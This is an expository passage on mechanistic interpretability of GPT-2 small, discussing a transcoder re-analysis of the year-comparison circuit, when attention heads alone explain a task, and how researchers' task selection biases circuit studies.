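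Even with all its features, the transcoder did not match the original layer. Adding the 24th most variable feature, which raised all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. The comparison of features and neurons covered only one of the circuit's four MLP layers. The re-analysis supports the original account, in which heads retrieve the year and MLP layers compare it, and clarifies one step.

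### Tasks that suit an account based on heads

For names, arguments and acronyms, the answer is already in the prompt, or differs from a token there only by a space. The hard part is finding the right position, which attention heads do. Attention heads can therefore explain nearly the whole method, though MLP layers may still have to put the tokens into a form that the heads can use. For years, the model must find "32" and then use it to make a whole range of other numbers more likely. Factual recall about longer names also depends on MLP layers, which add much of the information that heads later extract.

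Attention heads can solve some tasks that require more than copying. Gould, Ho and colleagues found in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* that two heads are mostly responsible for completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". Each day has one successor, so a head can store the answers in its OV table. An attention-only model could in principle store the year comparisons in the same way, with a table in which "32" raises the logits of every larger number. Hanna and colleagues' result therefore shows how GPT-2 small solves the task but does not prove that the task requires MLP layers.

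These cases are also a poor guide to how often heads alone are enough, because researchers did not choose them at random. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because it had an interpretable algorithm, and they concentrated on heads because the task required moving information between positions. Members of the team later called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", since it favours behaviour researchers can already see clearly and expect to explain. In *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, Redwood Research asked for more behaviours to study and gave indirect objects and acronyms as examples.

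The docstring researchers chose their task even more directly, by searching for text that a four-layer attention-only model predicted much better than a three-layer one. This method favours tasks in which an extra attention layer helps. A search for text that models with MLP layers predict much better than attention-only models of similar size would probably find very different tasks.
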